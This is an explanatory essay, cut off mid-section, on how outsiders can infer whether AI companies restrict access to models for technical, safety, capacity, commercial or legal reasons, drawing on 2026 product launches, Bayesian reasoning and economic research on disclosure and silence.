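# How to Tell Technical Limits from Business Choices When AI Companies Restrict Access

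## What AI companies restrict, and why the reason is hard to infer

AI companies seldom offer everything they have built to everyone who wants it. A company may launch an assistant in one country but not another, sell a model only to organisations it has vetted, or block certain requests from all its customers. A restriction is any limit a developer sets on who can use an AI system, where they can use it, or what they can use it for, including a delayed or partial launch. Only some developers explain their restrictions, and outsiders can seldom check those explanations, so they have to infer the cause from whatever else they can see.

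AI developers usually restrict access to a model, which is a trained program made up of a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or code. Most leading developers keep the parameters on their own computers and sell access through apps or an interface for programmers. This lets them turn away a request, a customer or a whole country. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of that control, because anyone can download the parameters and run them. Keeping the parameters private does not fully protect a model, because a rival can train a cheaper model on the stronger one's outputs, a technique called distillation.

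Companies also restrict when people get access. Developers often use a staged release, opening a system to successively larger groups before general availability, when any ordinary customer can use it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra this way in September 2026. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations got it first, and that paying subscribers and outside programmers were to follow "in the coming days".

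### Limits on place, user and task

A geographic restriction depends on where the user is. Google's Gemini Tasks, launched in 2026 as Gemini Spark, books travel, makes purchases and calls businesses for users. *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Google added 184 markets to the six countries it already served, but not Europe.

A user restriction depends on who the user is. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos.

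Whether a feature restriction applies depends on the task. For example, Fable's safeguards prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, according to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's published report on the previous version's abilities, tests and safeguards.

One product can have several of these limits at once. In July 2026 Google opened Spark to AI Pro subscribers in the United States and to AI Ultra subscribers almost everywhere (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*). Neither a Pro subscriber in Brazil nor an Ultra subscriber in France could use it, and the reasons may have been unrelated.

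### Five possible causes

| Cause | Meaning | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Capability shortfall | The system does not do the job well enough for the developer to offer it without the limit | A better system |
| Safety shortfall | The system could cause harm that its present safeguards do not adequately prevent | Better safeguards |
| Capacity shortage | The developer lacks the computing power to serve everyone who would use the system | More chips, or a model that costs less to run |
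| Commercial choice | The developer restricts for revenue, bargaining power, publicity or protection from rivals | A change in what pays |
| Legal bar | A law or government order forbids the offering or attaches conditions to it | A change in the law, or a product that complies |

The first two causes both concern what the system can do, and "it isn't ready" covers either. But a model may be too weak to sell, or it may be too strong for the safeguards around it, and the remedies run in opposite directions. More training helps a travel assistant that books the wrong flights. More training makes matters worse when the trouble is that the model finds software flaws faster than anyone can repair them; there the developer needs better safeguards, or customers it can trust. (Weakness can also be the danger, as when a robotaxi company keeps its cars off roads they cannot yet handle.)

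Researchers inside the industry take the commercial and capacity explanations seriously. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, many from leading AI companies, in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would release models good enough to speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The reasons raised for secrecy included protecting a competitive advantage (12 interviews), limited computing power (10), and security or the spread of capabilities, including by distillation (6). But financial pressure to release models also came up in 10 interviews.

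These are forecasts about a special class of model, from the 25 people who accepted out of 182 invited. The number of interviews that mention a motive also doesn't measure how much it influences a company's decisions. Still, the forecasts give some reason not to treat safety or law as the default explanation.

### Why one restriction fits several causes

As of September, Google had not said why Gemini Tasks was unavailable in Europe, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google adds three features to its AI plans*. Simons attributed the gap, "ostensibly", to privacy regulations. That is a sensible first guess with some general support. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Euronews, 2026) reported research linking such rules to later launches of language models. Constantin pointed to a different body of law, noting that Google would within weeks have to let rival assistants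 on Android phones match the feature, and that Apple had blamed a similar demand for keeping its rebuilt Siri out of the EU.

Neither explanation covers everything. The July exclusions included Nigeria, where European law does not apply. In December, Google vice-president Josh Woodward credited new Gemini models with the expansion to 184 markets. That would make sense if the older models made too many mistakes or cost too much to run for so many people. So limited capability or limited capacity could explain the earlier restrictions, whether or not European law also played a part.

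The reason for Astra's staged release is also hard to infer. OpenAI gave access first to customers of its cybersecurity programme. A company worried about misuse might well choose them to give defenders a head start, but so might a company that was short of chips and wanted to begin with a small group, or one that wanted to please its best corporate customers. *Сем Альтман визнав проблеми із запуском GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, gave two causes, technical problems and the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws, an ability OpenAI rated as critical. OpenAI had spent several weeks strengthening the safeguards before the launch, so safety may have been the main cause of the weeks of delay, and technical problems the main cause of the further days of waiting.

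A restriction can also result from one cause leading to another. In June 2026 the White House ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off access for everyone, saying it could not reliably comply with a ban on foreign nationals alone, according to an AFP report that Ammon News carried as *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). The order led to the shutdown, but Americans lost access too because, by Anthropic's account, it could not reliably tell them from foreign nationals. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, Anthropic said it would soon begin restoring access, as Geo News reported in *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, says Anthropic* (2026).

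A useful test for a restriction with more than one cause is to ask whether it would remain if one cause were removed. Sometimes it would remain whichever cause was removed. For example, if a product breaks a privacy law and also works badly in the local language, repealing the law alone would not bring it to market, and neither would fixing the language alone. The company can then truthfully name either cause, and it will presumably name the one that suits it.

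Citing safety as the reason for a restriction often makes a company look good. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) describes a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already disclosed flaw in Windows. That result is useful both as a warning to Windows users and as advertising for the model, and a reader cannot tell from the result alone which purpose mattered more to the company. A company can also blame regulation for a missing feature, so that disappointed customers complain to the regulator. And a company whose product fails can say it has chosen to concentrate on a few partners or keep the technology for its own use, which sounds better than admitting that the product does not work.

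The stated reason may still be true. A company with a dangerous model has good reason to call it dangerous, and a company facing a real legal barrier will cite the law. But a company with neither problem might give the same explanations.

Outsiders also can't infer a company's test results from its restrictions. Many developers set capability thresholds, levels of test performance that trigger some response. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that some companies stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others require stronger safeguards. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore make different decisions while following their own rules. The paper argues that this inconsistency makes developers' choices hard for regulators and users to understand.

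### Weighing the evidence with odds

A piece of evidence helps to separate two causes only if it is more likely under one of them than under the other. The rule for using it is a form of Bayes' theorem: posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. For two causes A and B and an observation E,

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

The prior odds are the probability that A is the cause, divided by the probability that B is, before seeing E. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing E if A is the cause, divided by the probability of seeing E if B is.

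Suppose a company sells an assistant that makes telephone calls, but doesn't offer it in Norland, a fictional country with a strict privacy law and a language that few people speak. An analyst considers two possible causes: the law prohibits the product, or the assistant doesn't handle the language well enough. Based on the company's past launches, the analyst judges the language problem to be twice as likely. The prior odds of the legal cause are therefore 1 to 2, a probability of one third.

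The analyst then learns that the company has also left out a neighbouring country that has the same privacy law but where people speak English, which the assistant handles well. The analyst would expect this exclusion 80% of the time if the law is the cause in Norland, and 20% of the time if the language is. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Multiplying the earlier odds of 1/2 by 4 gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the legal bar, so its probability has risen to two thirds.

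Next, a spokesperson announces that the company hopes to reach Norland soon. The analyst thinks a company would say this 60% of the time under either cause, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1. Woodward's "We're hoping to enable it for Europe next" probably provides similarly little evidence about the cause.

The same calculation applies to an official reason. Suppose the company had blamed the privacy law at the outset, and that it would do so 90% of the time if the law were the cause and 60% of the time if the assistant were weak. The ratio is 1.5, which raises the original odds that the law is the cause from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4. The statement is some evidence for the law, but much weaker evidence than the neighbouring country provided.

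If the company leaves out a third country with the same law, the analyst cannot simply multiply by 4 again, because one policy may explain both omissions. Leaving a possible cause off the list also distorts the result. If the missing cause were a commercial choice half as likely as the legal bar, adding it would make the odds 2 to 1 to 1 and lower the probability of the legal bar from two thirds to one half. If two causes may have acted together, "both" belongs on the list as a separate possibility.

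The rule is useful even without exact numbers. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model at the same price, so serving a Mythos customer should take roughly as much computing power as serving a Fable customer. A company short of chips would have little reason to restrict Mythos and leave Fable open to everyone, so a capacity shortage is a poor explanation for the difference in access. The equal price is also evidence, though weaker, against the idea that Anthropic keeps Mythos scarce to charge more for it. It does not rule out publicity as a motive.

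### What a wrong guess costs

Constantin noted that Europeans were paying the same prices as everyone else for the same Google plans, without the feature that Google was using to sell them. A subscriber who expects a legal question to be resolved soon may reasonably stay, but if the problem is a weak product, switching to a competitor could be the better decision. A company that dismisses a safety restriction as marketing may also put off fixing the security flaws that the model can find.

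The reason for a restriction matters to investors. If the company lacks computing capacity, demand exceeds supply and new data centres should bring in revenue. If its models aren't capable enough, the same data centres may stand idle. An unreleased model may also be worth more inside the company than on sale. One researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing resources might do work that would cost $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries. Investors who confuse such a model with a failed one will undervalue the company or overpay for it.

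Regulators can do harm by misjudging why a company restricts access. They may weaken a privacy law to attract a product that was never ready, or dismiss a real legal obstacle as a bluff and leave the public without a useful service. The worst mistake may be to assume a company is protecting its profits when its model is unsafe, and press it to widen access. Because some mistakes do more harm than others, regulators should not always act on the likelier explanation. Suppose the odds are 2 to 1 that a company is withholding a model for commercial reasons and not because it is unsafe. A regulator should still leave the restriction in place if releasing an unsafe model would do more than twice as much harm as withholding a safe one.

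## What economic theory and experiments say about silence and vague reasons

A company that restricts an AI system may not explain why, or may give a reason too vague to check. Economists have studied both kinds of conduct since the early 1980s, usually in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. Their central result, called unraveling, is that under certain conditions buyers can infer bad news from silence, because every seller with better news would have disclosed it. Those conditions seldom hold in full, and how much an outsider can learn from silence depends on which of them fails.

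### Why silence should reveal bad news

Suppose many companies sell AI assistants, and each knows the quality of its own product, a number from 0 to 100. Quality is spread evenly over that range, so a tenth of the companies fall between 0 and 10. Buyers can't see the quality, so they pay what they expect it to be. A company can publish its number at no cost, and buyers can check it, so a company may keep quiet but gains nothing by lying.

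If every company keeps quiet, buyers expect the average, 50. A company whose quality is 80 then earns only 50, so it publishes, and so does every other company above 50. The silent companies now lie between 0 and 50, and buyers who realise this expect 25 from them, so companies above 25 also have a reason to publish. The threshold keeps halving, to 12.5, then 6.25, and after seven rounds it is below 1.

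The process can stop only at a threshold x where the company exactly on it does equally well either way. Publishing earns x. Silence earns the average of all the silent companies, x/2. So

$$x=\frac{x}{2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=0$$

Every company with a quality above zero publishes, and buyers are right to assume the worst of any that does not.

The result goes back to two papers from 1981, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Milgrom imagined a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman may conceal any of them and be as vague as he likes, but his report must be true. Because he could always tell the buyer everything, he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full truth would. The buyer's opinion is therefore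 never too low. But a rational buyer's opinions are right on average, so they can't ever be too high either, and the buyer ends up with an accurate opinion whatever the salesman does.

This applies to vague claims as well as silence. If the salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer concludes that it only just meets it. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism". A reader with the same attitude would take "available in more than 100 countries" to mean 101.

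Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that each missing item is no better than the worst one reported. A developer that publishes ten test scores out of hundreds is in much the same position. Its readers should assume that, on a common scale, the other scores are no better than the weakest of the ten.

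All of this requires the buyer to know that something is missing. Milgrom wrote that the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can rarely verify such a statement from an AI company.

### When silence is less damning

Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), added a cost of disclosing. Suppose that publishing costs each company 10, on the same scale as quality. The company on the threshold now earns x − 10 by publishing and x/2 by keeping quiet:

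$$x-10=\frac{x}{2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=20$$

Companies with a quality below 20 stay silent, and buyers expect a quality of 10 from them. Buyers still think less of a silent company, but they no longer assume the worst. If the cost is 40, the threshold rises to 80 and silent companies have an average quality of 40, not far below the 50 buyers would expect if they knew nothing about a company. If the cost is above 50, nobody publishes and silence carries no information.

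For an AI developer, the main drawback of an explanation is usually the information it reveals. To show that it is short of computing capacity, a company might have to disclose how many chips it has or what each answer costs to produce, both trade secrets that would help rivals. To show that a model is dangerous, it might have to describe the attacks that get past its safeguards, which would help attackers. Outsiders should read less into silence when an explanation would reveal such details. Naming the law that blocks a launch usually reveals much less, so a company that cannot name one deserves more suspicion.

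Verrecchia assumes that disclosure costs every company the same amount. In AI, the cost may be highest for the companies with the best models, because they have the most valuable secrets and the most dangerous details. Suppose that companies' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that publishing reduces a company's value by 60%. The best company would be valued at 40 if it published, but at 50, the average, if it stayed silent along with all the others. It therefore stays silent, and so does every other company. An outsider then cannot tell a company with an excellent model from one with a poor model.

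Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), took up the possibility that a silent company has nothing to disclose. Suppose that publishing is free again, but half of the companies have no evidence about their own quality and cannot prove that they have none. They make up half the market and their quality averages 50. Companies that do have evidence, but whose quality is below the threshold x, make up x/200 of the market and average x/2. Buyers cannot tell the two apart, so every silent company earns the average of them all. A company on the threshold is indifferent when its quality equals that average:

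$$x=\frac{\frac{1}{2}\cdot 50+\frac{x}{200}\cdot\frac{x}{2}}{\frac{1}{2}+\frac{x}{200}}$$

Multiplying out gives x² + 200x − 10,000 = 0, so x = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41. A company that knows its product is worth 5 can stay silent, and buyers will value the product at about 41. That valuation is reasonable because about 71% of the silent companies really have no evidence. If only one company in ten lacked evidence, a larger share of the silent companies would be hiding low values, and the threshold would fall to about 24.

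In AI, evidence is often missing because nobody has run the test. A developer may never have measured how well its assistant handles phone calls in Danish, or asked biologists to check what help its model would give someone making a weapon. Outsiders can't easily tell a developer that hasn't run a test from one that ran it and disliked the result. They can infer more from silence when they know the test took place, for instance because the company has promised to run it before every launch.

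### Vague reasons as cheap talk

When a company blames "regulatory uncertainty" or "safety" for a restriction, outsiders can't check the claim. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that the amount of information cheap talk can carry depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

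Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100. The public wants an accurate estimate but knows only that every value is equally likely. The developer wants the public to overestimate the danger by 10 points, because some alarm advertises the model's power but too much would lead to a ban. The public then couldn't rely on an exact figure. If the true danger were 40, the developer would announce 50, the public would learn to subtract 10, and the developer would start announcing 60.

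A coarser statement can still be informative. Suppose the developer can say only "low" or "high", and says "low" when the danger is below 30. The public then estimates the danger at the midpoint of the range, which is 15 for "low" (0 to 30) and 65 for "high" (30 to 100). A developer whose model is at exactly 30 would like the public to believe 40. Both estimates are 25 points away from that, so it has no preference, while a developer below 30 prefers to say "low" and one above 30 prefers "high". The public therefore learns a little, but with a bias of 10 points, a scale with more than two levels would not work. If the developer wanted the public's estimate to be 25 or more points too high, no statement would carry any information.

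Companies explaining a restriction often have a stronger bias than that. If blaming the law always looks better than admitting to a weak product, companies with either problem will blame the law, and readers will learn little from the statement about which problem a company has.

Cheap talk does work when both sides want the same thing. A company with idle servers gains nothing by telling users that the servers are full and asking them to come back at night. The same claim deserves less trust when the company makes it to investors as proof of overwhelming demand.

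A company can also make its reason more credible by being specific. A lawyer can't evaluate "regulatory uncertainty," but can read a specific article of a law and judge whether it forbids the feature. Outsiders can test a stated error rate by using the product. A statement that is hard to check still carries weight if lying is expensive. Suppose a false reason is worth $10 million to a company and the chance of exposure is 5%. The threat of exposure deters the lie only if exposure would cost the company more than $200 million. Statements to investors or a court sometimes carry a risk that large, but a spokesperson's remarks seldom do.

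### Actions that cost something

Actions can be more convincing than words when they are harder for someone who is bluffing. Michael Spence's 1973 work on the job market is the usual example. As Milgrom summarises it, talented workers use higher education to signal their talent to employers. The signal works if studying is easier for talented people, because imitating them is then not worth the effort for others.

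A guarantee can work the same way. Suppose an accurate travel assistant gets 1 booking in 100 wrong and a careless one gets 20, and both companies consider paying customers $100 for every mistake. The promise would cost the accurate company $1 per booking on average and the careless company $20. If customers will pay $5 more for a guaranteed booking, only the accurate company gains by offering the guarantee, so customers can believe it.

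Restricting access is a costly signal of a company's concern about safety only if the product would otherwise sell. A company whose product does not work loses little revenue by withholding it, so it can easily imitate a cautious rival. Withholding is therefore convincing only alongside other evidence that the product works. Anthropic has such evidence for Mythos 5.2, since it sells the same underlying model to the general public as Fable 5.2. A company that has shown its model to nobody could supply such evidence by letting independent specialists try it, which risks embarrassment only if the model is weaker than the company says.

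### What people make of silence in the laboratory

Unraveling depends on buyers thinking through the seller's motives. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this, using a game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average, so withholding bad news was not a mistake.

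*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) used a similar game and added a version in which senders could be vague. Each of the 158 participants, recruited in Munich, played 15 rounds as either a sender or a receiver, with a new random partner each round. In every round the sender saw a number from 0 to 5, each equally likely, and the receiver tried to guess it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. After each round both players learned the number and the guess.

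Half the participants played under a precise rule, which allowed the sender to disclose the exact number or nothing. The others played under a flexible rule, which allowed any range that contained the number. A sender with a 2 could say "2 to 5", which is true but flattering. A receiver who thinks about the sender's motives should guess 2, because a sender with a 3 would have said "3 to 5". A naive receiver guesses the middle of the range, 3.5.

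To compare guesses across messages, Deversi and colleagues measured where each guess fell in the range of numbers that the message allowed, from 0% for the lowest to 100% for the highest. When a sender stayed silent, the range was 0 to 5.

| | Precise rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 78 | 80 |
| Rounds in which the sender disclosed something | 51.5% | 75% |
| True number, average position in the range | 25% | 13% |
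| Receivers' guess, average position in the range | 33% | 25% |
| Guess in rounds 1 to 5 | 38% | 32% |
| Guess in rounds 11 to 15 | 27% | 19% |

On average, receivers guessed too high under both rules, but their guesses clustered at two answers, the sceptical one and the naive one. Deversi and colleagues classed 57% of the receivers as sophisticated, meaning that they hardly ever gave the naive answer, and the rest as naive. Under the precise rule, senders behaved much as the theory predicts for a mixed audience. They almost never disclosed a 0 or a 1, disclosed a 2 in 40% of cases, and disclosed the higher numbers more than 80% of the time.

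Senders earned more by being vague than by staying silent. When senders chose the most profitable kind of message, receivers guessed 3.40 on average under the flexible rule and 2.87 under the precise one. Naive receivers' mistakes were about a quarter of a point smaller under the precise rule. Across all receivers, the improvement was only 0.06 points, which could be chance. It became larger and statistically significant when Deversi and colleagues dropped the 30% of rounds in which senders had played badly. They argue that companies resemble the better players, which is plausible, but they chose that comparison after seeing the data.

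The case for requiring precision is therefore stronger for naive audiences than for audiences in general. Requiring precision is also more practical than requiring disclosure, because anyone can see that a published reason is vague, whereas a regulator may find it hard to prove that a silent company knew something. Deversi and colleagues suggest that a rule requiring precise statements from those who choose to speak could work where compulsory disclosure would not. They also point to theoretical work in which forcing firms to reveal what they know leads them to find out less, which for an AI developer would mean running fewer tests.

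Deversi and colleagues review other experiments, which give mixed results on how naive people are. Three studies published between 1989 and 2003 found complete unraveling once participants had played enough rounds. Those games had several receivers and an auction, so competition among bidders may have contributed to this result. A 2020 experiment by Li and Schipper, in which people took turns as sender and receiver, found a high level of strategic reasoning on both sides. But a 2019 study by Jin, Luca and Martin found that full disclosure can mislead as well. Senders had to reveal their number but could present it as the sum of a long string of figures. Those with low numbers made the sum complicated, and some receivers got it wrong because they overrated their ability to work it out. A long technical report on an AI model may mislead a confident reader in the same way.

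### Films that critics did not see

Laboratory games involve small stakes and artificial numbers, but film studios make a similar choice with millions of dollars at risk. They usually show a new film to critics before it opens. When they don't, a moviegoer who follows the unraveling argument should conclude that the film is bad. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (*To Review or Not to Review?*, 2012) examined 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10 to 30% more US box office revenue.

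*Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) covers US film releases from 2000 to 2009. The films withheld from critics before release were worse, averaging 30 out of 100 with critics, and none reached 67. Fans rated them about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than films of comparable quality that critics had seen in advance, as one would expect if people had bought tickets hoping for something better. In Mexico, where films typically opened after the American reviews had come out, withholding was less strongly associated with revenue.

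This evidence is observational. Studios choose which films to withhold from critics, and they never withhold good ones, so the extra revenue may partly reflect the kind of film that does well without reviews. For example, some bad films may have excellent trailers, which would fill cinemas and also give studios a reason to keep critics away. If so, studios should get the best results when they market withheld films heavily. Brown and colleagues found the opposite, but they could not rule out every hidden factor of this kind.

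They also estimated how far moviegoers follow the unraveling argument. On a scale that spreads films evenly from 0 to 100, someone who takes no steps of this reasoning assumes that a withheld film is average, a 50. Someone who takes one step realises that studios would show critics anything above 50, and so expects a 25. The estimates imply that from 2000 to 2005 moviegoers expected withheld films to be about a 25, when they actually averaged 13. From 2006 to 2009 they expected a 50, and the true average was 24. A model with limited reasoning fits the data only slightly better overall than one in which moviegoers assume the worst, but the second model wrongly implies that withheld films earn less than similar films shown to critics.

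Studios withheld about 6% of films in the earlier period and 18% in the later one. They seem to have learned that silence was profitable, but moviegoers did not learn to distrust it. Brown and colleagues suspect that young moviegoers keep replacing those who have learned, but they cannot prove it.

### Applying the results to AI companies

Ordinary customers of an AI company are probably much like moviegoers. They make a few purchases and have little time to study the seller, and new, inexperienced buyers join them every month. Investors, rivals and regulators have more practice. IR Impact's *IR papers* (2023) describes a study of more than 60,000 American earnings calls, in which managers present their company's results to investors. Managers with disappointing results often talk about the growth they expect. The more they did this, the more negatively investors reacted, but investors saw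 through it only gradually. Expertise therefore helps, but it doesn't protect people immediately. A company also tends to give customers and experts the same public explanation, and it may accept some suspicion from experts if most customers believe that explanation.

The laboratory results may overstate how well people learn. Receivers in Munich found out the true number after every round, and they still guessed too high in the last five. People who watch AI companies may wait years to find out why a product was missing from their country, and often they never do. Repeated dealings make a company more honest only if its false explanations are eventually exposed. Rivals can help expose them, because they have the skill to examine a product and a motive to publicise its faults. But rivals are also the reason a detailed explanation hurts the company that gives it, so strong rivals may lead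 to more silence as well as more scrutiny.

A more basic difference is that everyone in the models and games agrees which news is good, because the sender always wants the receiver to believe in a higher number. When a company restricts access, the most embarrassing explanation depends on who is listening. A company with a weak model may want customers to think the model is too powerful to release, while a company with a dangerous model may want regulators to think the company is merely short of chips. In a 2018 experiment that Deversi and colleagues cite, Hagenbach and Perez-Richet tested games with circular incentives of this sort, in which each type of sender would like to pass for another. Receivers did worse in those games than in games without circular incentives.

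As of September, Google had not said why Gemini Tasks was missing from Europe. Its silence is hard to interpret, even for a sceptic who assumes the worst, because the worst explanation may be different for customers and for Google. A customer might think the worst explanation is that the product makes too many mistakes. Google's lawyers might worry more about any statement suggesting that the company was withholding the feature to avoid sharing access with rival assistants.

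Silence is easier to interpret on a narrow question. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* gives the example of a firm that sells in Boston and New York but tells investors only how it is doing in New York. An investor who knows about the Boston business has good reason to suspect the firm is doing worse there. Similarly, suppose a developer publishes its assistant's error rates in thirty languages but not Danish, although it sells the assistant in Denmark. Everyone agrees that fewer errors are better, the company can measure them cheaply, and publishing one more figure would reveal no secrets. The conditions for unraveling nearly hold, so a Danish customer should expect the assistant to do badly in Danish.

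## What companies publish of their own accord

AI companies voluntarily publish a good deal about their restrictions. Laws in California and the European Union now require some of this information, but companies still choose most of what they publish. A published reason for a restriction helps outsiders only if they can compare it with something else, such as a test result, a date or the company's later conduct.

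### From country lists to system cards

A supported-country list shows where a company offers a product, but the company usually doesn't explain why it left a country out. The date a country is added can still hint at the reason, because the addition may come soon after a law changes or a new model arrives.

Release notes describe how a product works and who can use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, from June 2026, limits Mythos to approved customers in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software, but gives no reason. It also says that when Fable declines a programmer's request, the reply identifies the classifier responsible, a separate program that screens requests on a given subject. Customers can therefore learn which restriction applied to their request, but not necessarily why it exists.

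According to the same note, Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days, including data from customers who normally insist that it keep none. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft restricted the model internally for that reason, and that Fable was missing from the menu in the company's internal version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Someone who saw only the menu might have guessed that the model was weak or that the two companies were in a dispute.

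System cards give the fullest explanations. Anthropic's 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains why Fable passes advanced biology requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Part of the evidence was an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, paired with AI specialists, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, though much less clearly than earlier models had, and it restricted Fable anyway. The card lets outsiders see what the company relied on, but six biologists are too few to settle the matter, and most outsiders could not repeat the exercise because they lack the unrestricted model.

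Claude Opus 5, a later model, answers biology questions without passing them to another model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Anthropic's reason, which is that Opus 5 is less dangerous in that field. Any biologist with a subscription can test that claim, which is a better opportunity than the earlier model offered.

Companies sometimes admit to a capacity shortage too. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, subscribers could use Fable at no extra cost until 22 June 2026 and then had to buy credits, but Anthropic planned to restore it to ordinary subscriptions once it had enough capacity. Outsiders can't check how many idle chips Anthropic has, but they can check whether subscribers still have to buy credits after large new data centres open. If they do, the extra revenue would become a more likely explanation.

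A company can also restrict access for safety reasons but make the restriction broader because it is in a hurry. Anthropic wrote in the card that it had favoured broad, robust classifiers over precise ones to launch Fable sooner. A chemist whose harmless question went to Opus 4.8 in June had run into a safety restriction, but another few months of work might have narrowed it.

### How much companies disclose

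In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models, from training data to effects on society. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six that did not, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies could then respond and add to their disclosures.

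The companies averaged about 41 on the index. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

The average seems to have fallen sharply from 58 in 2024, after rising from 37 in 2023. Some of the fall may be because Wan and colleagues changed the questions and added companies, but some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it remained among the top three.

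xAI and Midjourney still disclose less than IBM, so silence hurts companies less than the theory of unraveling predicts. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclose more, perhaps because corporate buyers ask harder questions than consumers do.

The gaps make restrictions harder to explain. Companies are especially secretive about how much computing power they use for training, and those that withhold this figure are unlikely to disclose how much they have left for customers. They publish many test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. None adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the test questions. A model trained on those questions can score well and still do the job badly, so a high score doesn't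 rule out a lack of capability.

A company can also get a high total score without explaining its restrictions. How a developer decides on releases was one of many topics in the earlier editions, so a company could do well on the others without explaining why its product was unavailable in certain countries.

### Safety frameworks leave the decision open

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which test results require which safeguards, or no release at all. A firm framework would help outsiders check a company's decisions about access. Suppose a company promised that only vetted customers could use any model that scored above 50 on a hacking test. If it then restricted a model that scored 30, outsiders would know that this rule was not the reason. They would also know that the company had broken its promise if it gave everyone access to a model that scored 70.

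Real frameworks are seldom so firm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 that companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

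Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. Such a policy allows either a release or a restriction, so readers can infer little about the test results from either decision. It is often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero.

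Under their safety policies, several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. Such a company could lift a restriction the week after a rival launched a similar model. That would look like a commercial decision, and might be one, but it would also follow from the policy.

Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic, because nobody knows exactly what the next model can do and a rigid rule could turn out to be wrong. They also assessed what companies had written, and a company may be more cautious than its vague framework suggests or may not follow an impressive one.

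Even Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, restricts models for reasons outside its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. When it withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, mainly because of the model's hacking skills, it stated in a system card footnote that the decision did not stem from that policy. Fable also had extra biology limits, although Anthropic placed it below the relevant threshold. These frameworks set minimum precautions, which companies can exceed for good or bad reasons, so an outsider can't conclude that a restriction was commercially motivated just because the framework didn't require it.

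### Fable 5's invisible limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch post listed three subjects on which Opus 4.8 would answer in Fable's place: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic promised in the post that users would know whenever this happened.

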